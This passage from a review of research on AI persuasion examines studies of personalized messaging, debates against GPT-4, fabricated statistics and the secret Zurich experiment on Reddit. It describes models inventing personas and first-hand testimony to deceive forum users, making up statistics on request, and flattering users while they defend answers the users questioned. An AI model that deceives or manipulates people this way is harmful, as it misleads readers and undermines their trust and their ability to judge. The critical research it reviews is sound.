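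The vocabulary of the English articles also changed. Words of belonging, such as "we" and "community", became more common (Cohen's d = 0.64), as did words about memory in articles for baby boomers (d = 1.02) and internet slang in articles for Generation Z (d = 0.73). Words for nationality and ethnicity also became more common overall (d = 0.50), but the prompt included an instruction to mention nationalities. It included none to evoke nostalgia, so the increase in memory words is better evidence of how models write for older people.

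The 42 percent increase may not come entirely from personalization. The comparison excludes targeted articles that a model judge considered not personalized. Grok-2 (91 percent) and GPT-4o (85 percent) tailored their articles far more successfully than the small open model Vicuna (41 percent), so their articles make up a larger share of the personalized group than of the generic one. If these two models use more techniques in general, the average would rise even if personal data had no effect. The judge was also fairly unreliable, and so were the human labels behind it. Kappa for whether a text was personalized ranged from 0.10 in Hindi to 0.48 in Portuguese.

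Articles for Brazil and India contained the most techniques on average (5.01 and 5.52), but no other country's articles were in Portuguese or Hindi. The four countries with articles in English or Russian all had averages between 3.74 and 3.94, and the generic average of 3.01 combines all four languages. The high counts for Brazil and India may therefore reflect the language, or how the classifier handles it, more than the audience.

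Including personal details about the reader in the prompt also made the models slightly more compliant. They produced the false article without a refusal or disclaimer in 82.2 percent of well-formed responses with those details and 78.2 percent without them.

### Presentation and substance

Counting words and techniques can't show whether a model has changed its argument or only its presentation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each. The experiments used GPT-4 to try to change participants' views on immigration or on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their earlier survey answers.

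The researchers used software that converts a text into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When they mapped these lists, the generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters. They then had GPT-4o summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. When they mapped the summaries, the two groups largely overlapped. GPT-4 had evidently changed the presentation more than the central argument, although a one-sentence summary leaves out examples and supporting points that may have differed.

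The tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive. Every approach tested, including two kinds of conversation, shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the study was large enough to detect differences of two points or more.

### GPT-4 with an opponent's personal details

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues staged 600 short debates with 900 people in the United States for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent had access to the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate had a timed opening, rebuttal and conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

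The researchers compared the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent:

| Opponent | Odds relative to a person without personal data | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 percent of the time. This follows from the 81.2 percent increase in odds, which turns even odds into odds of 1.812 to 1, or a probability of 1.812 / 2.812.

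That comparison changes both the debater and the available data, so measuring the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues later corrected a calculation error, which raised the p-value to 0.07 (*Author Correction*, 2026). Personal data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent. By the same conversion as before, GPT-4 with the data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60 percent of the time, with an interval from 49 to 69 percent. The experiment is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personal data or none.

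In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue. They may have persuaded themselves by arguing for it, so an opponent would have had to overcome this effect to persuade them.

Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in the mix of word types or in readability between the arguments GPT-4 wrote with personal data and those it wrote without. They suspect that GPT-4 instead chose different issues to raise. If so, their result is nearly the reverse of that of Argyle and colleagues, who found that the presentation changed but the main argument changed little. The methods differ enough to explain this. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences per stage in the debates, which left little room for a distinctive style, and word counts miss many differences that a comparison of meaning would detect. To test their explanation,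 Salvi and colleagues would have to code which issues came up in each debate.

### Tailored messages against generic ones

A larger experiment found no advantage for tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. One group read a generic message. Another read a message tailored to one to nine of their own attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. A third read a message tailored to incorrect attributes, so that a Democrat might get a message meant for a Republican. A control group read no message.

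| Issue | Correct attributes | Incorrect attributes | Generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The figures are shifts in points relative to the control group. On average, correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from generic messages or from messages tailored to the wrong person, but the mistargeted messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. Each additional attribute added 0.13 points, which was not significant.

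On NATO, messages tailored to the reader's actual attributes were much more persuasive than messages tailored to incorrect ones, so GPT-4's tailoring did affect persuasion. But the generic message was even more persuasive. GPT-4 may have given up its most widely appealing arguments to tailor the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts similarly suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on who is reading. They also suggest that GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe, or may write in stereotypes by treating a varied group, such as Democrats, as if it held a single typical opinion. The small effect of extra attributes fits the first explanation well but doesn't rule out the others, since a model that is wrong about readers when given one attribute may still be wrong when given nine.

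The tailoring may also have been too subtle. The prompt told GPT-4 not to mention the personal details, and readers of tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the text would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz raised this objection and also argued that demographic facts are a poor substitute for detailed psychological information. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point but disputed the second, arguing that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have these data but rarely have personality scores.

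### Personal details and fabricated statistics

Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, combined personalization with invented evidence. Their 33 participants each took part in six trials. In four, they debated GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model. In the other two, they read a text, one written by a person and one by the model. The topics, such as whether companies should have to disclose their effects on the climate, came from the list that Anthropic had used.

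Participants first described their opinion and rated it from 1 to 7. In the debates, they argued for their own side, and the model argued against it in three replies of about 200 words. The four kinds of debate differed in the model's instructions:

- plain: persuade the user to change their opinion
- personalized: tailor the argument to the user's age, gender, profession, education, country and five personality traits
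- fabricated statistics: use data with believable sources, and make them up if necessary
- combined: have one copy of the model analyze the user, a second propose statistics to suit that analysis and a third write the reply

Most models refused when the prompt contained words such as "deception", but many, including GPT-4o-mini, complied when the prompt simply allowed made-up statistics. The researchers suggested adding a decimal place to make a number look less invented. In a combined debate with a teacher about moderation on social media, the model cited a survey in which 62 percent of users believed that moderation led to healthier discussion. The model made up nearly all the statistics in debates that used the fabrication prompt. The researchers told participants at the end that statistics had been made up.

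| Trial | Chance of a shift toward the side argued | Average shift on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 42.7% ± 17.1 | 0.78 ± 0.46 |
| Personalized debate | 34.0% ± 16.9 | 0.48 ± 0.47 |
| Debate with fabricated statistics | 43.5% ± 16.9 | 0.82 ± 0.45 |
| Combined debate | 51.0% ± 17.0 | 1.15 ± 0.45 |
| Text by a person | 32.1% ± 16.3 | 0.83 ± 0.46 |
| Text by the model | 45.9% ± 17.1 | 0.72 ± 0.46 |

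These results are too imprecise to rank the strategies. With 33 trials of each kind, the percentages correspond to about 14 people for the plain debate, 11 for the personalized one, 14 for fabricated statistics and 17 for the combined approach. The order could change if a few people had responded differently. The margin of error for the difference between two kinds of trial is larger than the 17-point margin for each one alone. If the trials were independent, it would be about √(17² + 17²), or 24 points, while the biggest gap between any two debates is 17 points. The paper presents the 19-point gap between the combined debate and the human-written text as its main result, but that gap is also within the margin.

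The two measures rank the texts differently. The human-written texts were the least likely to shift someone's opinion but produced the second-largest average shift, because a few people changed their opinions a lot. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one between the plain and combined debates, researchers would need about 560 debates of each kind.

Even a larger sample couldn't show whether any advantage of the combined debate came from one of its additions or from all of them together, because it introduced personal data, invented statistics and a private discussion among three copies of the model at once. No debate used only genuine statistics, so the experiment also can't show whether invented ones persuade better than real ones.

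Timm and colleagues also read the debates to explain the results. They observed that the personalized replies used many of their words to empathize with users and restate their opinions, which left less room for facts. This explanation is plausible because replies were limited to about 200 words, and it fits the UK experiments, in which models told to listen and draw out the user's views persuaded less than those told to give information. But they did not count the words or facts in the replies, and the personalized debates may have done worse only by chance. The model instructed to fabricate statistics was also told to appear to empathize, so any harm would have to come more from the lost evidence than from the empathy. Counting the factual claims in the saved plain and personalized debates would be an easy test.

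They attribute the modest result with fabricated statistics to the model often choosing numbers that didn't matter to the user. It gave one supporter of climate disclosure rules a figure for how much the rules would cost companies, which is unlikely to persuade someone who already favors regulating them. The combined approach was meant to avoid this by analyzing the user before inventing the numbers.

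### Why the studies disagree

The studies gave models different personal data. Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic and political facts, while Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tailored political ads to personality. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people judged these ads more persuasive than generic ones. The personalized debates in *Tailored Truths* used both demographics and personality but showed no gain, so richer data don't guarantee a better result. Personal data could also guide which identity a model claims for itself, as some model-written comments on Reddit did, but these experiments did not test that.

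People's ratings of a message may also differ from its effect on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change their decisions about donating to charity. A reader may likewise recognize that a tailored ad suits someone like them without changing their opinion.

Hackenburg and Margetts expect that personalization could help more in a conversation than in a single message, because a model can build on what it knows over several turns. But a conversation also gives a generic model information about the user that it would otherwise lack. In *Tailored Truths*, even the generic debater received the user's initial rating and stated opinion, then read the user's arguments at every stage. Age and personality scores may add little to that information.

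Finally, the apparent benefit of tailoring depends on the comparison text. On NATO, tailored messages did 4.7 points better than messages meant for the wrong person but 2.8 points worse than a good generic message, and both differences are statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues' largest effect similarly comes from comparing personalized GPT-4 with human debaters. A more persuasive generic text leaves less room for tailoring to improve on it.

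The disagreement about persuasion may therefore be smaller than it looks. The pooled gain in the UK experiments was only 0.43 points, and none of the other studies could reliably detect such a small effect. Hackenburg and Margetts' tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than their generic ones, but the reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.8, which includes the UK result.

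## Observing model persuasion in use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people knew they were taking part in research. Two other collections of text come from settings closer to ordinary life, and they show behavior that studies miss when people read a single message in a survey. In the first, researchers secretly posted model-written comments in Reddit debates, where readers assumed the writers were people. The models gave false personal testimony, and readers took it as real. In the second, management consultants questioned GPT-4's advice on a business case, and their conversations show what a model does when someone keeps challenging its answer.

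### The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Members of ChangeMyView can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how well model-written comments persuaded people who did not know about the experiment. The team's anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how each comment came about:

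1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software randomly assigned each remaining post to a generic, personalized or community-aligned condition.
3. In the personalized condition, a model read the last 100 posts and comments by the post's author and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalized ones. For the community-aligned condition, the team used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
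5. A model judge compared the candidates in a knockout tournament.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

A researcher also reviewed the comments for harmful or unethical content.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
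| Written by people | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The guessed personal details made no clear difference, in line with most experiments on tailoring. The gap between models and people is much larger, but several things besides better arguments could have widened it. Each model comment was the judge's pick from 16 attempts, while the human average includes hasty replies. The team also discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. If deleted posts seldom led to deltas and the human average includes them, the comparison overstates the models' lead.

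The instructions also gave the models an advantage over honest people. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt that the team planned to use. It forbade lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and describe past experiences. The researchers apparently counted a false statistic as deception but not a false life story. Willison points out that the results could therefore show that debaters who invent stories, human or machine, beat those who don't.

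### Why the experiment drew condemnation

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators made it public on April 26, 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the main objection was that the team had manipulated people without their consent. The experiment also broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking with people.

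The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify going ahead. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. That method avoids deceiving people, but it can't show whether an unsuspecting person changes their mind during a live debate.

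According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

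404 Media also quotes the prompt for guessing people's personal details. It included the false assurance that the users had given informed consent and that there was therefore no need to worry about ethics or privacy.

### Invented lives as evidence

Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) coded 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total as 1,783, so the coded set covers about 86 percent. The coded comments span 1,515 threads, more than the 1,061 posts in the Zurich team's abstract, so the published delta rates exclude many of them.

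| Content of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement, correction or a challenge to a premise | 93.3% |
| Outside authority, such as a law, study or report | 74.8% |
| Agreement or concession | 72.6% |
| Claimed first-hand experience | 64.7% |
| Reference to the reader's identity | 46.1% |
| First-person identity | 42.9% |
| Appeal to what people generally believe or expect | 15.5% |
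| Position in an organization | 6.5% |
| Formal training or expertise | 3.9% |
| Forum rules or norms | 0.1% |

A language model has no ethnicity, job or childhood, so every first-person identity in these comments was invented. One account claimed to be a centrist with a Hispanic wife, described how her relatives had immigrated, and said nearly all of them favored tight immigration control. Another, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen "firsthand" how a "men vs women" narrative hurts the most vulnerable people.

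Both comments use fabricated personal testimony, which is very hard to expose. Readers can't check a story about an anonymous stranger's wife the way they can look for the source of a statistic. Testimony is reasonable evidence when the witness was there and reports honestly, but Reddit users have no way to confirm either. Such testimony can also discourage replies, since few people want to accuse someone of inventing a sexual assault.

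Claims of experience were much more common than claims of identity. At least 21.8 percent of comments must have described first-hand experience without claiming an identity, so the 42.9 percent figure probably understates how often the models invented personal evidence. Claims of formal expertise were rare, although the accounts that posed as doctors and lawyers received a lot of attention. The models usually invented an ordinary person who had seen something first-hand.

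In Poungpeth and colleagues' simulated conversations, models offered personal testimony less often than Reddit users did. The Zurich comments suggest that this depends on the model's role. Most of those comments cited personal experience, and the models that wrote them were allowed to adopt a persona and had to pass as forum members. The two studies used different models and coding schemes, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

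### Disagreement and the comparison with people

Disagreement appeared in 93.3 percent of the models' comments, mostly because the forum's rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it. Agreement appeared in 72.6 percent, so at least 65.9 percent of comments contained both. A typical comment was therefore less hostile than the high rate of disagreement might suggest.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the models reversed the pattern of human arguments on the forum. Their baseline is earlier studies, including one by Verma and colleagues, in which most human counter-arguments cited no authority. When they did cite one, they relied more on experience than on outside sources. Agreement was about as common as disagreement. But the baseline comes from other threads, and the model comments were fairly long, with a median of 226 words, which leaves room for several kinds of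 authority in one comment.

The difference in outside authority is probably too large for these problems to explain fully. The difference in disagreement is harder to interpret because it depends on which human comments the earlier studies included. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that researchers still need to compare the model comments with human ones from the same threads.

No one appears to have checked the outside sources. The Zurich team reviewed comments for harm, and Jaidka and Ahmed report no fact-checking. The 74.8 percent therefore measures how often comments invoked a law, study or report, not how often those sources existed or supported the argument. In one case, the original poster had called a group of people stupid, and a comment defended them on the grounds that they included over 3,000 architects and engineers. A fact-checker could look up the number, and a critic using Walton's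 questions would also ask whether architects and engineers know about the subject.

### Cues to cognitive biases

Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for eight patterns from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of mental shortcuts:

| Cue | What counted | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Availability heuristic | A vivid case used to suggest that something is common or likely | 43.8% |
| Representativeness heuristic | Likelihood judged by fit with a stereotype or story | 40.5% |
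| Attribute substitution | An easier question answered in place of a harder one | 40.4% |
| Illusion of validity | Unwarranted certainty about a cause or prediction | 27.2% |
| Confirmation bias | Counterevidence suppressed or dismissed | 24.4% |
| Law of small numbers | A general rule drawn from a few cases | 20.4% |
| Affect heuristic | An emotional response used in place of analysis | 19.8% |
| Base-rate neglect | Known frequencies ignored in favor of a single case | 1.4% |

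The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than these figures show. It reports bias cues, "particularly confirmation bias, representativeness, and availability", in the large majority of comments. No single cue appeared in half of the comments, and confirmation bias ranked fifth, appearing in about a quarter. The percentages add up to 217.9, or about 2.2 cues per comment, so a large majority may well have contained at least one, but the paper doesn't report that share.

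Some of these cues resemble fallacies. The law of small numbers, for instance, is close to faulty generalization. But an argument labeled with one of these cues is not always a bad one. One comment accused the original poster of favoring a kind of intellectual aristocracy. Its writer claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained complex social issues better than most political analysts do. Llama 3.3 70B, which did the coding, labeled this as availability, representativeness and affect. If the original poster had claimed that only educated people understand politics, one such construction worker, if real, would be a fair counterexample.

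The counts also can't show that any comment made readers rely on a shortcut. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the comments' text and did not compare the deltas earned by comments with and without each cue.

### How reliable the counts are

Jaidka and Ahmed checked the coding most thoroughly for bias cues. Two people reviewed 50 examples from each category, and the model's labels agreed with theirs at kappas of 0.895 and 0.920. These values are probably too high, because the annotators only judged labels that the model had already assigned, and the researchers had revised the instructions using the same examples. The researchers also call the accuracy an upper bound.

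For identity, the researchers reviewed 100 cases and found no systematic errors, but they don't give an error rate. For agreement and authority, they relied on an earlier validation of the scheme on similar text. They therefore report no check on these comments for the 64.7 percent figure for claimed experience or the 74.8 percent figure for outside authority.

References to the reader's identity seem to be overcounted. The definition covers only characteristics of the person the comment addresses, but in three of the four published examples, the marked words name groups under discussion, such as teenagers, Abrahamic faiths or American tourists. The person addressed may not belong to those groups.

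The released data do not link comments to a model or condition, so nobody can tell from them whether Claude invented fewer identities than Llama, or whether personalization led to more of them. Jaidka and Ahmed write that at least some agents had instructions to disregard ethics in their persuasive exchanges. But the published instruction not to worry about ethical implications comes from the prompt for guessing personal details, so it is not evidence that the models writing the comments received such an instruction.

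The knockout tournament makes it harder still to infer what the models usually write. Suppose that 20 percent of candidate replies claimed an identity. When only one of two candidates did so, suppose that the judge preferred it 65 percent of the time. If *p* is the share with an identity before a round, the share among the winners is

p² + 2 × 0.65 × p × (1 − p).

The first term covers pairs in which both candidates claimed an identity, and the second covers pairs in which only one did. Choosing one reply from 16 takes four rounds, and the share of replies claiming an identity rises from 20 percent to 25, 30, 37 and 44 percent. The starting figures are made up, but they show how a judge's modest preference could make an occasional tactic common in the posted comments.

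### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues, examined GPT-4's replies to consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) without selecting among them in this way. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, says the consultants had to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged the consultants' prompts and categorized the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

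Accounts of the study give different numbers of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants, while Walsh refers to 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. Most likely, 244 consultants used the model and 72 of them challenged it. The 4,339 prompts would then average about 18 per person, which is more plausible for one business case than the 60 per person if only 72 had taken part. On this reading, about 70 percent of the consultants did not challenge GPT-4 in the conversation, although they may have checked its work elsewhere.

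The researchers grouped the tactics by Aristotle's three appeals:

| Appeal | Examples from GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|
| Ethos | Apologizing for an error but treating it as minor, displaying calculations, blaming the user for missing data |
| Logos | Comparing data, citing precise-looking figures, reframing the analysis to support the original answer |
| Pathos | Affirming the user's input, mirroring the user's language, writing "we" as if the two were partners |

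Displayed calculations count as ethos here because they make GPT-4 look like a careful analyst, but other teams would code them as logos. The count for each appeal therefore depends on what the coders thought a passage was meant to achieve.

When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 typically defended it. Walsh describes three stages of this defense. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support its conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered the consultant and assured them of its effort and transparency, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it combined claims about its credibility, more logical argument and attempts to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

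An apology followed by the same recommendation is the most troubling pattern, because it can look like a correction. The added statistics are harder to judge, because many consultants had asked for clarification or justification, and evidence is a reasonable response. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that users had not asked for. To separate an honest defense from pressure, a coder would have to record whether each reply addressed the consultant's objection.

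The conversations also can't fully establish that the challenges caused the escalation. Consultants who got a satisfactory answer presumably stopped asking, so the later stages come only from conversations where the disagreement continued. Comparing them with equally long conversations without challenges would help show how much of the change came from the challenges. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?*, a newsletter from a company that sells training in checking AI output, counts 132 challenges and claims that escalation followed every one. Neither Walsh nor Stackpole makes a claim that strong.

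Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, attributes the behavior to a design that favors "adoption and stickiness". Transcripts alone can't establish this, because GPT-4 might have defended its answers because its training rewarded replies that users liked, or because its training text contained many examples of people defending their own answers. These summaries also don't include the number of consultants who accepted a wrong recommendation after GPT-4 defended it.

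### An old model and a debatable answer

Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, considers the study dated because it uses ancient Greek categories and a model from 2023, and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. A business student might defend a recommendation against a professor in much the same way, and Downes argues that language models are designed to imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer. The researchers do not appear to have replied publicly.

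The age of the categories is the weakest of these objections, since researchers still use them and what matters is whether coders can apply them consistently. The age of the model is a more serious objection. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes tests by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers challenged correct answers about climate from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly after the first challenge. Illingworth then tried something similar in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and one of the three backed down.

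Models also differ in how easily they give in. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study that repeatedly presented seven models with the same false statement. Depending on the model, they affirmed it in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of responses, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. So not all language models hold their position as firmly as GPT-4 did. But the tasks also differ, since an investment recommendation leaves far more room for argument than a question of fact.

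Persistence is a fault only when the model's answer is wrong or the objection is good, so it matters whether the business case had a correct answer. It probably did, because an earlier experiment with BCG consultants, by several of the same researchers, graded recommendations on a business case as correct or incorrect. Even so, a consultant's challenge could have been mistaken. The climate tests have the opposite limitation. They challenged only correct answers, so they could not show whether models readily correct their errors.

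Challenging a model's answer helps a user only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones. If a model drops 40 percent of its answers under pressure, whether they are right or wrong, the user can't tell from its response whether the original answer was right. If it drops 70 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones, its response is evidence of whether the answer was right. Neither the BCG study nor the climate tests provide both rates. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking a model's answers outside the conversation, which is sensible whether the model tends to defend its answers or abandon them.
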